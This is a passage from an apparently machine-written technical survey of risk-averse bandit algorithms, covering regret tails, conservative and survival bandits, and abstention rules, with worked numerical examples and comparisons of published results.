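Fan and Glynn's matching upper bounds cover families with one unknown parameter. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to bounded payoffs and to heavy-tailed payoffs with a known limit on a moment. It proves an upper bound on the regret tail of a generalized KL-UCB policy. When the possible payoffs form a known finite list, this upper bound matches the lower bound exactly, so −1.09 is the true exponent in the running example.

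Panda and Agrawal also show that their two broad classes lack the property that forces a 1/x tail on every problem. For the heavy-tailed class, their counterexample uses a best arm that always gives a reward of 1, so its early rewards can never be unusually low. One pair of arms is enough to violate the property, so the result doesn't rule out tails close to 1/x on other problems in these classes.

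### What a lighter tail costs

Fan and Glynn make the tail lighter by widening the range of plausible means. Their modified KL-UCB allows a divergence 1 + b times as large, where b is a positive number the player chooses. For normal arms, this multiplies the bonus by √(1 + b). An arm's first payoff must then fall √(1 + b) times as far below the other arm's mean to cause the same delay, so the probability of a delay of x rounds falls from about 1/x to about 1/x^(1+b).

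The policy explores 1 + b times as much, and its mean regret grows by the same factor. Fan and Glynn proved that this is the smallest possible increase. If the chance of spending a fixed share of the rounds on a worse arm falls as fast as 1/T^(1+b) on every problem, then over long horizons mean regret must be at least 1 + b times the Lai-Robbins bound.

With b = 1, the lowest mean regret in the running example rises from about 17 to about 34 at 10,000 rounds. The policy shelves the risky arm until round 4,800 only after eight straight losses of 8, rather than after four such losses, so the chance of shelving it that long drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million. Simulations with normal arms over 7,000 rounds agreed with the predicted exponents for b up to 0.75.

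### When the player misjudges the variance

The 1/x tail depends on the policy having the correct model of the payoffs. Suppose a policy for normal arms is designed for a variance of σ², but the true variance is σ₀². For the policy to stop playing the best arm for T rounds, that arm's first payoff still has to fall about σ√(2 ln T) below the other arm's mean. Payoffs that low are more common when σ₀² is larger, and the tail exponent changes from −1 to −σ²/σ₀².

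| True variance / assumed variance | Tail exponent | Mean regret grows at least about as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | ln T |
| 1.5 | −0.67 | T^0.33 |
| 2 | −0.5 | T^0.5 |
| 4 | −0.25 | T^0.75 |

Even a slight underestimate therefore makes mean regret grow as a power of T instead of logarithmically, on a fixed problem with a clear best arm. Fan and Glynn's simulations with variance ratios from 1 to 4 matched these exponents.

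Suppose a player applies the normal rule to the risky arm and its first payoff is −8, which happens in one run out of ten. If the player assumes the correct variance of 9, they try the arm again at about round 74. If they assume a variance of 1, they wait more than 10^16 rounds.

Payoffs that depend on earlier payoffs cause similar damage, because poor results then come in streaks. If payoffs are normally distributed and each has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous one from the same arm, the exponent is at least −0.54, even when the policy knows the variance. In another of Fan and Glynn's examples, the best arm pays 1 in 80 per cent of pulls and the gap is 0.1. The exponent is −1.34 if payoffs are independent, but rises to −0.58 if the best arm pays 1 with probability 0.875 after a 1 and 0.5 after a 0.

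The wider bonus protects against these errors too. Mean regret stays logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed variance. A player who thinks the variance might be twice the estimate can therefore choose b = 1, which roughly doubles mean regret if the estimate is correct.

### Why knowing the horizon helps

Researchers had noticed the heavy tail long before Fan and Glynn calculated its exponent. In *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments* (2007), Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári considered policies with logarithmic mean regret less attractive when the risk of much larger regret is taken into account. In 2009 they proved that the probability of UCB1's regret exceeding a large multiple of ln T falls only as a power of ln T. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) adds that using variance estimates, as UCB-V does, does not change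 the form of the tail.

Salomon and Audibert (2011) proved in *Robustness of anytime bandit policies* that all any-time policies, which do not use the horizon, share this weakness. If payoffs can have any distribution between 0 and 1, no any-time policy can make the probability that its regret exceeds a multiple of ln T fall faster than every power of ln T. An any-time policy must also do well at short horizons, so it has to cut back exploration early, when a few bad payoffs can still mislead it.

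A policy given the horizon in advance can postpone this step. UCB-H, introduced by Audibert and colleagues in 2009, replaces ln t in the UCB1 bonus with ln T, which makes the bonus larger in early rounds. Its regret is of order ln T with probability at least 1 − 1/T. Salomon and Audibert proved that no policy can do significantly better, even if it is given the horizon.

The same change helps KL-UCB in the running example. In one run out of 1,000, the any-time version does not play the risky arm from about round 70 to round 580. With ln 10,000 in the index from the start, the policy sets the arm aside only after five straight losses of 8, which happens in one run out of 100,000.

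Knowing the mean of the best arm can replace knowing the horizon. Salomon and Audibert designed an any-time policy with the stronger guarantee for a player who knows this mean but not which arm has it. Such a player can tell that a better arm exists whenever the current one falls short of that mean.

### Logarithmic regret rules out an exponentially small tail

Multiplying the exploration term by a constant changes the exponent, but the probability of very large regret still falls only as a power of 1/T. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) set a much stricter standard in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*. They call a policy light-tailed if, on every problem, the probability that regret exceeds a fixed share of T falls at least as fast as e^(−T^β), up to a constant in the exponent, for some positive β.

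A policy provably cannot be light-tailed if its mean regret grows more slowly than every power of T on each fixed problem. Such a policy soon stops testing an arm that looks worse. If that arm is actually the best one, a few unlucky pulls can lead to very large regret. The chance of this shrinks exponentially with the number of pulls, so a light-tailed policy, which must keep the chance near e^(−T^β), needs about T^β pulls. With only about ln T pulls, the chance shrinks only as a power of 1/T.

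Near-optimal worst-case regret leaves more room, because it allows about √T units of regret on every problem. Simchi-Levi and colleagues use this room by changing the bonus:

UCB: σ √(η ln T / N)

modified rule: σ √(η T ln T) / N.

Here σ measures the spread of the payoffs and η is a tuning constant. For the same η, the modified bonus is √(T/N) times as large, but it shrinks as 1/N instead of 1/√N.

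A policy stops pulling the best arm for good only if that arm's payoffs so far fall short of the other arm's mean by a total of about the bonus times the number of times the best arm has been pulled. With σ = 1, η = 2 and 10,000 rounds, the required shortfall under UCB is 4.3 after one pull and 43 after 100 pulls. Under the modified rule, it is 429 after any number of pulls. A few bad payoffs cannot add up to that much, and over many pulls the arm's higher mean makes such a shortfall less likely.

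The same formula shows how much this protection can raise mean regret. The policy pulls a worse arm until that arm's bonus shrinks to about the size of the gap, which takes roughly σ√(ηT ln T) / gap pulls. Multiplying by the gap gives a regret of order √(T ln T), whatever the gap is. This matches UCB's order in the worst case but is much higher on easy problems. With a gap of 0.5 and the settings above, mean regret over 10,000 rounds is about 400, compared with about 30 for UCB.

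In return, the chance of a regret of order T falls about as fast as e^(−√T). More generally, when a > 1/2, the chance of a regret of order T^a falls as e^(−T^(a−1/2)), apart from constants in the exponent. Simchi-Levi and colleagues proved that no policy with worst-case regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, can achieve a higher power of T in this exponent.

Underestimating σ does little harm, because it has the same effect as choosing a smaller η, and the tail stays exponentially small for any positive η. It does more harm with UCB, whose worst-case regret grows at least about as fast as T^(1−2η) when η is very small.

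### More exploration early and less later

With the same η, the modified bonus is never smaller than UCB's, so the policy explores less in later rounds only if the player chooses a smaller η. Simchi-Levi and colleagues used smaller values in their simulations. They ran 500 rounds with two arms, whose means were 0.8 and 0.2, and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. They varied the tuning parameter, κ = σ√η, from 0.1 to 0.8.

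UCB had its highest average reward at κ = 0.8, and the modified rule had its highest at κ = 0.1. With these settings, the modified rule's bonus is larger than UCB's for an arm's first seven pulls and smaller afterwards. The larger early bonus makes the policy less likely to abandon the best arm after a few low payoffs, and the smaller later bonus lets it settle on an arm quickly.

Over 5,000 runs, UCB averaged 390.2 at its best setting and the modified rule averaged 393.3, while always playing the better arm would earn 400. The two rules differed mainly in spread. Especially when κ was small, UCB had a visible group of runs with totals near 100, which is what the worse arm alone would earn. The modified rule had almost no such runs at any setting. At κ = 0.1, UCB averaged only 349.7. A run stuck on the worse arm loses 300, so this average suggests that about one run in six got stuck.

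A second test used four arms with means of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average rewards were as follows.

| κ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 339 | 349 | 360 | 369 |
| Modified rule | 371 | 361 | 339 | 310 |
| Modified rule, horizon unknown | 369 | 360 | 336 | 306 |

Protecting against very bad runs did not lower the average here if the player chose a suitable κ. With a large κ, the modified rule wasted many rounds on worse arms.

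The comparison is somewhat unfair to UCB. Its average was still rising at the largest κ tested, and the usual UCB bonus for this noise corresponds to κ = 1.41. A wider bonus would also have left fewer runs stuck. The horizon was too short to show much about the extra regret that the modified rule accumulates on easy problems over long runs.

### How much average regret buys how much safety

A player can choose a policy between the extremes of logarithmic regret and regret of order √T. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, worked out the best possible tail for these intermediate policies. These policies let mean regret grow as T^β on a fixed problem and as T^α in the worst case, where α is at least one half and β is at most α.

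With α = 1/2, the options look like this, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

| Mean regret on a fixed problem | Best possible chance of regret of order T |
|---|---|
| ln T | a power of 1/T |
| T^(1/4) | e^(−T^(1/4)) |
| √T | e^(−√T) |

The table gives the chance for the hardest problem at each horizon. The policy can collect more evidence before it drops an arm if the player accepts more regret on average.

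Smaller regrets are harder to guard against when the policy doesn't know the horizon T. On a fixed problem, a policy that knows T can make the chance of regret above x as small as e^(−T^β) for any x well above T^β. Without knowing T, the smallest achievable chance is e^(−x^β), because the policy can build up a regret of x by about round x, when it has explored only about x^β times.

Suppose β = 1/4 and the horizon T is 10,000. Ignoring constants, the chance that the regret x reaches 100 is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, if the policy is given the horizon, and e^(−3.2), or about 1 in 24, if it is not. For regrets close to T, the two chances are almost equal because x^β is close to T^β.

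Simchi-Levi and colleagues write that knowing the horizon T gives no such advantage in the worst case, but their formulas support this only when β equals α. For a regret of x, the worst-case exponent is the smaller of x/T^(1−α) and a second term, which is T^β if the policy knows T and x^β if it doesn't. With α = 1/2, β = 1/4 and x = T^(3/4), the exponent is T^(1/4) with a known horizon and T^(3/16) without one.

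Their policy for a known horizon uses the smaller of two bonuses:

η₁ (T/K)^α √(ln T) / N and η₂ √(T^β ln T / N).

The bonus with 1/√N applies first and keeps the policy from dropping an arm on weak evidence. After about T^(2α−β) pulls of an arm, the bonus with 1/N becomes the smaller of the two and limits further exploration. With two arms, α = 1/2 and β = 1/4, this happens after roughly 1,000 pulls in a run of 10,000 rounds. If β is positive, an error in σ changes only the constants in the regret bounds.

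### Weighting large mistakes more heavily

In *Generalizing the Regret*, Mussi and Metelli (2025) let the player choose a function g that sets how much each mistake adds to the regret. Gaps are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a pull of a worse arm adds g(gap) instead of the gap itself. If g(gap) = gap², for example, 20 pulls with a gap of 1 add 20 to the regret and 40 pulls with a gap of 0.5 add only 10, although both add 20 to ordinary regret.

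The function must give the best arm a penalty of zero. Otherwise it can change which arm counts as best, and Mussi and Metelli construct a case where every policy then has linear regret. When the condition holds, UCB1 needs no modification. For payoffs with spread σ, its weighted regret is at most a constant times

σ² ln T × (sum over worse arms of g(gap) / gap²),

and no reasonable policy can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The function g affects the cost of each wrong pull but not the number of pulls needed to recognize a worse arm.

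Squaring the gaps also slows the growth of worst-case regret from √T to ln T. This is because, as a gap gets smaller, the penalty per pull falls as fast as the number of pulls needed to detect the gap rises.

A player who wants to avoid large mistakes needs to raise the gap to a power above 1. Mussi and Metelli suggest the square root as a form of loss aversion, but it has the opposite effect for gaps between 0 and 1. It raises a gap of 0.01 to 0.1 and leaves a gap of 1 unchanged.

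Even then, the penalty applies to each pull separately, so it doesn't depend on how the mistakes are spread across runs. One run with 10,000 wrong pulls counts the same as 100 runs with 100 wrong pulls each. With two arms, every mistake has the same gap, so g multiplies mean regret by a constant and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. To penalize the rare run that gets stuck, the player has to apply the power to a run's total regret, as in Fan and Glynn's result on higher moments.

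## Keeping the running total above a floor

Most of the policies described so far choose an arm without checking how much the player has already won or lost. A policy can instead track the running total and take a risk only when a bad result would still leave the total above a set floor.

### Building a reserve with a default arm

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to test new designs for its website but can't afford to fall more than 10 per cent behind what the current design would have earned. The current design is the default arm, and the company knows its mean, μ₀. After every round t, the policy must satisfy

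sum of the means of the arms played so far ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t.

α is the share of the default's earnings that the player is willing to give up, 0.1 here, and is unrelated to the CVaR level. The reserve is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Each pull of the default adds αμ₀ to the reserve, and each pull of an arm with a mean below (1 − α)μ₀ reduces it.

One simple policy plays only the default until the reserve covers the highest regret that a UCB policy could build up in the whole run, and then starts exploring. If that regret is 200, α is 0.1 and μ₀ is 0.5, this takes 200 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 4,000 rounds. The policy may incur regret in all of these rounds, so its worst-case regret is about 1/(αμ₀) times that of UCB.

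Conservative UCB, the policy that Wu and colleagues propose, saves only enough for the next trial. Each round has these steps.

1. Compute an upper and a lower confidence bound for the mean of every arm.
2. Find the arm with the highest upper bound, which is the one UCB would play.
3. Compute the reserve that would remain after a pull of this arm if the mean of every arm except the default were at its lower bound.
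4. Play the arm if this reserve is at least zero. Otherwise play the default.

With K arms besides the default, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of order

√(KTL) + KL / (αμ₀),

where L grows like ln T. The first term is the usual worst-case regret of UCB, and the second is the price of the floor. This price is an added amount, whereas the save-first policy multiplies the whole regret. Testing an arm lowers the estimated reserve by at most about 6L / gap before the policy has learned enough about it, and the default then needs a limited number of rounds to make up the difference. Halving α doubles that number. But if the default is almost as good as the best arm, these rounds add little regret even when α is very small.

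The policy keeps the running total above the floor with high probability, and it can learn μ₀ during the run without increasing the order of its regret. If an adversary chooses the other arms' payoffs, the extra regret term in the corresponding policy's bound is of order 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀), ignoring logarithmic factors. Wu and colleagues left open whether this increase is necessary.

### The least that a floor can cost

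Wu and colleagues also proved a lower bound. Unless α is extremely small for the horizon, every policy that meets the floor on all problems has a regret on some problem of at least the larger of

K / (51.5 αμ₀) and √(KT) / 7.2.

A rough calculation explains the first amount. Testing K arms well enough to detect a lead of size Δ over the default takes about 1/Δ² pulls of each. If the arms are instead worse than the default by Δ, the tests lose about K/Δ of reward in total. The floor allows a total loss of only αμ₀T, so the policy cannot test for leads much smaller than K/(αμ₀T). If one arm has a lead of about that size, missing it for T rounds adds about K/(αμ₀) to the regret.

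With four other arms, μ₀ = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the floor raises this lower bound only when α is below about 0.6 per cent. For larger α, the bound comes from the ordinary difficulty of learning.

The argument uses only the total at the end of the run, so a player who has to meet the floor only in the last round cannot improve on this worst case. Timing still made a large difference when Wu and colleagues simulated a default with mean 0.5, one better arm with mean 0.6 and three worse arms with mean 0.4. A policy designed to meet the floor only in the last round had much lower regret than Conservative UCB because it could explore early, but it broke the floor in the early rounds. At α = 0.1, Conservative UCB's average regret per round eventually came close to UCB's.

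### A floor on the rewards themselves

Wu and colleagues' floor applies to the means of the arms, so it doesn't protect the player from bad luck. In the running example, let the default be an arm that always gives a reward of 0.8, the mean of the steady arm, and let α be 0.1. The risky arm's mean of 1.0 is above the required 0.72 per round, so playing it from the start satisfies the constraint, but the player may still have a total of −8 after one round.

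*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) applies the floor to the rewards the player actually receives. Before each trial, its policy checks whether the total would stay above the floor even if an arm other than the default returned its lowest possible reward. If so, a standard policy such as UCB chooses among the other arms. If not, the policy plays the default, so the floor holds with certainty.

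In the example, the risky arm can lose 8 in a round in which the floor rises by 0.72, so the policy needs a reserve of 8.72 before every pull of that arm. Each round of the default adds 0.08 to the reserve, so the policy first tries the risky arm after 109 rounds. Each reward of +2 then raises the reserve by 1.28, and each loss of 8 lowers it by 8.72. The reserve grows by an average of 0.28 per pull of the risky arm, so the policy eventually stops needing the default. By then it has played the default about 300 times on average.

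The table compares the two policies over 10,000 rounds. The figures for Conservative UCB use UCB1's margin and the risky arm's true mean instead of its observed average.

| | Always risky | Conservative UCB | Floor on actual rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls of the default | 0 | 9,575 | 300 |
| Mean regret | 0 | 1,915 | 60 |
| Expected number of −8 payoffs | 1,000 | 43 | 970 |

Conservative UCB is so slow because it has to estimate the risky arm's mean, which is 1.0. After 425 pulls, its lower bound for that mean is still about −1.1, so by that bound, each further pull would reduce the reserve. It keeps returning to the default until about round 30,000, when its mean regret has reached about 4,600. The stricter policy doesn't need to estimate the mean because it can calculate its reserve exactly.

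As the last row shows, a floor on the running total does not make severe losses rarer once the total is high enough to absorb them. Both policies eventually settle on the risky arm.

Du and colleagues prove that the floor increases expected regret by an amount that does not depend on the horizon. Their proof requires a default whose reward is known and positive, or at least stays within a known positive range. The steady arm doesn't qualify because its reward is sometimes −1.

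The experiments compared the policy with UCB and Conservative UCB on 24 to 144 arms that paid 0 or 1, with a default reward of 0.7 and a best arm that averaged 0.8. Early on, UCB fell below the floor, but the protected policies did not. Later, the policy's regret exceeded UCB's by a constant amount and was far lower than Conservative UCB's.

Du and colleagues also set a floor on mean-variance, a score that penalises variability. For rewards between 0 and 1, their guarantee requires a risk tolerance ρ above 2/(αμ₀), which is about 29 for α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.7. At that tolerance, a 0.01 higher mean outweighs any possible difference in variance, so the floor is very close to one on the mean alone.

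### Cheaper ways to meet the floor

Conservative UCB has high regret mainly because it can only estimate how far its running total is above the floor. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a version that checked the floor using the arms' true means, and its regret was almost the same as UCB's.

Their own policy makes two changes. First, it estimates the reserve from the total reward received, with a single margin for luck, instead of adding up a separate lower bound for each arm. If the policy has pulled ten arms 100 times each, the separate margins add up to an amount proportional to 10 × √100 = 100, while a single margin for all 1,000 pulls is proportional to √1,000, or about 32.

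The second change is to what the policy plays when UCB's choice is too risky. Conservative UCB plays the default, which gives no information if the default's mean is already known. The improved policy plays the arm with the highest upper bound among those the reserve can cover, and plays the default only if none of them looks better than the default.

Garcelon and colleagues compared the policies on 70 problems, each with ten arms paying 0 or 1, over a million rounds at α = 0.05. They report results for the problem where the new policy improved least, and it still had less than half the regret of Conservative UCB. The better estimate of the reserve cut regret by 43 per cent by itself, and the better choice of arm by itself cut it by 12 per cent.

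A manager may also check the total only every few days. The policy can then count the default pulls it could still make before the next check as part of its reserve. If the check in the running example came every 200 rounds, the policy could try the risky arm in the first round, because the remaining 199 rounds would make up for a loss of 8. The extra regret shrinks as checks become less frequent.

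The same approach works when the best choice differs from round to round. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) consider a company that already has a method for choosing which advertisement to show each visitor. Their policy departs from this method only when the reserve would cover any loss, even under the least favorable parameters that fit the data. For a fixed probability of error, the maximum number of rounds in which it falls back on the old method doesn't grow with the horizon. In a test on joke ratings by 19,181 users, the improved policy of Garcelon and colleagues had less than half the regret of the 2016 policy.

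### Ruin

*The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) studies a player who has no default arm, only a starting budget B. The player adds every reward to the budget, and the run ends for good if the budget falls to zero or below. The paper's examples are a drug trial that must stop if patients do too badly and an investor who runs out of money.

Suppose a player always uses the same arm, which pays −1, 0 or +1, and wins are more likely than losses. The probability of ever reaching ruin is then

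(probability of −1 / probability of +1)^B.

For the steady arm and a budget of 20, this is (1/9)^20, or about 8 in 10^20. For other payoffs, the probability is at most e^(−θB), where θ is the positive number at which the average of e^(−θ × reward) equals 1. For the risky arm the equation is

0.9 e^(−2θ) + 0.1 e^(8θ) = 1,

which gives θ = 0.151. With a budget of 20, the risky arm therefore leads to ruin with a probability of at most e^(−3.02), or about 5 per cent. The exact figure is 3.6 per cent, because the bound ignores how far the last loss takes the budget below zero.

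A player who knows both arms can get most of the safety of one and most of the reward of the other. The table shows three plans for 10,000 rounds with a budget of 20.

| Plan | Chance of ruin | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always risky | 3.6% | 9,640 |
| Always steady | almost zero | 8,000 |
| Steady for 100 rounds, then risky | below 1 in a million | 9,980 |

The third plan gives up 20 units of reward at the start and avoids an average loss of more than 300. Protection raises the average reward here because ruin also ends all future earnings.

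UCB1 does not take the budget into account, but its large exploration bonus makes it split its early pulls almost evenly between the arms. Alternating between them gives a ruin probability of about 1 per cent, so exploration happens to make UCB1 safer here than always playing the arm with the highest mean. With other arms, exploration can instead cause ruin.

### Why no policy is best on every problem

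In an ordinary bandit problem, one policy can have low regret on every set of arms, because it has time to recover from early mistakes. Riou and colleagues proved that this is impossible when ruin ends the run. For every policy, there is a set of arms on which another policy earns more reward by an amount proportional to T. With a small budget, the first few pulls can cause ruin, so a policy that happens to start with the safer arm avoids it more often.

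The goal is a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy does at least as well on every problem and better on at least one. This is a weak guarantee, since a Pareto-optimal policy can still do badly on particular arms.

Their lower bound on the probability of ruin has the same form. For any division of the budget among the arms, the benchmark is the product of the probabilities that each arm, played alone, would lose its share. When payoffs are −1, 0 or +1, a policy whose ruin probability is below this benchmark on one problem must have a ruin probability above it on another.

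The bound shows how much the risk of ruin rises when the player does not know which arm is safe. Suppose one arm pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, while another loses more often than it wins. A player with a budget of 20 who knows which arm is which faces ruin with probability (2/3)^20, or 0.03 per cent. If the player does not know and has to allow each arm half the budget, the second arm is certain to lose its 10 if pulled long enough. The probability of ruin is then the probability that the first arm also loses its 10, which is (2/3)^10, or 1.7 per cent.

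### Dividing the budget among the arms

This division also gives a policy that attains the bound. The player assigns each arm a share of the budget and never plays an arm that has lost its share. Ruin then happens only if every arm loses its share, and the order of pulls doesn't affect whether an arm would eventually lose its share. All policies of this kind, which Riou and colleagues call EXPLOIT, therefore have the same ruin probability. The player can use UCB to choose among the remaining arms without raising that probability.

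The drawback is that the policy permanently drops an arm after a bad start, even if it is the best one. With a budget of 20 in the running example, each arm has a share of 10. For payoffs of this kind, Riou and colleagues set an arm aside once its share can no longer cover another loss of the largest possible size, which in this example happens when its total falls below −2. The risky arm reaches that point if it loses 8 in any of its first three pulls, which has a 27 per cent chance of happening.

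The paper's final policy can return to such arms once the budget has grown. It starts as above, but whenever the budget passes a multiple of nB², where n is a parameter, it divides the larger budget among all the arms again. As the budget grows, the policy behaves increasingly like UCB. With n = ln T, it is Pareto-optimal for payoffs of −1, 0 and +1.

The policy requires the horizon T in advance because any switch to a riskier arm at a fixed stage leaves a small chance of ruin that doesn't shrink as T grows. Riou and colleagues conjecture that no policy that runs without T is Pareto-optimal.

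The policies were tested with three arms, a budget of 9 and 20,000 rounds. One arm had the highest mean, another was the safest, and the third lost on average.

| Policy | Runs that ended in ruin |
|---|---|
| UCB | 10% |
| Thompson sampling | 30% |
| Divided budget with UCB | 5.5% |
| Divided budget, renewed with n = 1 | 8% |
| Divided budget, renewed with n = 10 | 4.5% |
| Divided budget, renewed with n = 100 | 7.5% |

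With only 200 runs per policy, the differences among the four protected policies mean little. By the formula above, all four should have a ruin probability of about 6.4 per cent. Their advantage over UCB is also uncertain, but their advantage over Thompson sampling is clear. The policy with n = 10 had the lowest regret. The one that never renewed its shares did about as badly as Thompson sampling, because it often had to stay with a worse arm until the end.

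### Putting a price on ruin

Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, let the player choose how strongly to avoid ruin. Their objective is the average change in the budget minus a penalty times the probability of ruin.

To score an arm, the policy simulates 100 futures in which it plays only that arm until the end. It draws each reward at random from those the arm has already returned. A future that ends in ruin counts as a loss of the whole current budget plus the penalty, and any other future counts as its total reward. The arm's score is the average of these results plus an exploration bonus, and the policy plays the arm with the highest score. Because each simulation starts from the current budget, an arm that scores well when the budget is large can score badly when it is small.

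Veroutis and Godin tried this on eight arms with normally distributed rewards, using 1,000 runs of 500 rounds and a starting budget of 0.5. The arms had means between −0.01 and 0.01 and standard deviations averaging about 0.1, so ruin was a risk throughout each run.

| Policy | Runs that survived | Average final budget |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 19.5% | 0.81 |
| Penalty 0 | 34.6% | 1.49 |
| Penalty 1 | 42.7% | 1.62 |
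| Penalty 10 | 69.7% | 1.72 |
| Penalty 100 | 73.6% | 1.84 |
| Penalty 1,000 | 74.6% | 1.74 |

Up to a penalty of 100, more caution raised both the survival rate and the average final budget. Only the step from 100 to 1,000 involved a trade-off between the two. A second version, whose exploration bonus depends on the budget instead of the number of rounds, gave similar results at high penalties.

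The test probably understates how well UCB can perform. UCB's bonus was still about 1.0 after about 60 pulls of each arm, while the arms' means differed by at most 0.02, so UCB played all eight arms almost equally often. The new policy used the same bonus, but the bonus mattered much less because the policy's scores covered all the remaining rounds and included the penalty. A UCB policy with a suitable bonus would be a fairer comparison. Veroutis and Godin give no regret guarantee and leave open how to define regret for two goals.

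### How catastrophe produces loss aversion

The policy of Veroutis and Godin avoids some risks even with a penalty of zero, because ruin would end its earnings. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Chen (2026) works out how a player with no aversion to losses should act near a catastrophe. The player knows all the probabilities, so it has nothing to learn. It maximizes average reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less, and the run ends if its wealth falls to zero.

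In one example, the player chooses between a certain gain of 1 and a gamble that wins 24 with probability 0.65 and loses 30 otherwise. The gamble gains 5.1 on average, but the best policy takes the certain gain at the 30 wealth levels nearest to zero, where one loss would ruin the player. It gambles at every level above that.

The opposite happens when both options lose on average. In Chen's second example, the choice is between a certain loss of 16 and a gamble that pays +30 with probability 0.4 and −50 otherwise, for an average loss of 18. When the total is far from zero, the best policy takes the certain loss, which is smaller on average. At the 16 levels nearest to zero it gambles, because the certain loss would end the run at once and the gamble has a 40 per cent chance of postponing the end. The best policy gambled at the levels closest to zero in all 69 declining cases that Chen solved.

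These two patterns resemble the caution over gains and risk-taking over losses in prospect theory, but the boundary alone produces them. A simple learning program that was not given the probabilities also learned both patterns, although it needed 500,000 practice runs and could restart after every catastrophe, which a player with one budget cannot do.

Chen also measures how much more a loss matters than a win, by dividing the future value that a loss removes by the future value that a win adds. Far from the boundary in the growing case, this ratio approaches

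(z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z), where β (pz + (1 − p) z^(−r)) = 1.

p is the probability of a win, r is the size of a loss divided by the size of a win, β is the factor by which the value of a reward shrinks with each round of delay, and z lies between 0 and 1. For p = 0.65, r = 1.25 and β = 0.95, the ratio is 2.23. Since the loss is 1.25 times the size of the win, the ratio per unit is about 1.8.

When β is close to 1, the formula reduces to p / (1 − p), the odds of a win, which are 9 for the risky arm. That arm's loss is four times its gain, so each unit lost removes 2.25 times as much future value as each unit gained adds.

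Unlike a loss weight that applies to every choice, this ratio affects choices only near the boundary. Far from the boundary, a win or a loss barely changes the player's chance of survival, so the player takes the option with the higher mean. A fixed loss weight above 9/7 would keep the player on the steady arm forever, while a player who fears only ruin moves to the risky arm once the budget is large enough.

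### Abstaining when a single loss has no limit

A reserve protects the player only if the loss from one pull is limited. Liaw and Plaut (2026) remove that limit in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each round, the player sees an input, such as a robot's sensor readings, and either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Following the policy gives an average reward of at most 1, but for some inputs the average loss can be arbitrarily large.

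The player needs some way to recognise danger without trying it. Liaw and Plaut make these assumptions:

- Inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The existing policy has a positive average reward at one familiar input, which serves as the origin.
- Similar inputs have similar average rewards. If two inputs are a distance D apart, their average rewards differ by at most LD, where the player knows L.

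Distance from the origin therefore limits how bad the result can be. Two impossibility results show why the player has to use this distance. One is that if the average distance of the inputs is infinite, any policy that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret on some problem. This includes standard bandit policies, which begin by trying every option.

The other result concerns inputs that are all a distance T from the origin. Acting might earn a reward of 1 each time, or it might lose about LT on the first attempt. A policy that never acts misses a total reward of T in the first case, and a policy that acts even once loses about LT in the second, so no policy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

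The proposed rule abstains whenever an input is outside a ball of radius ln T around the origin. It divides the ball into small cubes and estimates the average reward in each. It acts in a cube until the data show that even the highest plausible reward there is negative, and then always abstains there. The rule is pessimistic about unfamiliar inputs and optimistic, like UCB, about familiar ones. For 10,000 rounds and L = 1, the average loss from one action is at most about 9.

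When each input consists of n numbers, the expected regret is at most of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (probability that an input is outside the ball),

for fixed L and a fixed level of noise. The second term is what the player misses by abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. It becomes a vanishing share of T for any fixed distribution of inputs, but only slowly if distant inputs are common.

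The first term grows more slowly than T but is large at realistic horizons. Abstaining in every round has a regret of at most T. Even with n = 1 and constants ignored, the bound falls below T only after about 25 million rounds, and far later in more dimensions. The result proves that safe learning is possible under these assumptions but gives little information about how fast that learning can be.

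The protection also depends on the horizon T. The ball grows with T, so a player with more rounds ahead accepts larger single losses. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, because any fixed loss becomes small over a long enough run.

### A cap on each arm's risk

Other bandit models set a limit on each arm instead of on the total, like the minimum CVaR described earlier. Riou and colleagues describe one in which every reward comes with a separate measurement of risk, and the limit applies to that measurement. If risk in the running example is the average loss per pull, the risky arm has a risk of 0.8 and the steady arm 0.1. A cap of 0.5 rules out the risky arm however much the player has saved, while a floor on the total would allow it once the reserve could cover its losses.

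A policy that has to learn which arms satisfy a cap must also pull some that don't. According to Liaw and Plaut, work on learning such limits with a safe fallback generally assumes that one round can break the limit only by a bounded amount and that the fallback meets it by a known margin. Their abstention rule needs neither assumption, but it does assume that similar inputs have similar rewards.

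## When protection is worth its cost

Protection lowers the average reward whenever the safest arm is not the one with the highest mean. Whether it is still worthwhile depends on who bears the losses and how long that person has to recover them through later gains.

### One owner and many rounds

Suppose one person collects every reward, cares only about the total and cannot be ruined. Over 1,000 rounds, the risky arm brings in 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 95, and the steady arm brings in 800, with a standard deviation of 19. The risky arm's total is higher in about 98 per cent of cases. A policy that guards each round separately chooses the steady arm, which gives up about 200 on average and adds very little protection for the total.

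The table compares playing one arm throughout with playing the other.

| Rounds | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
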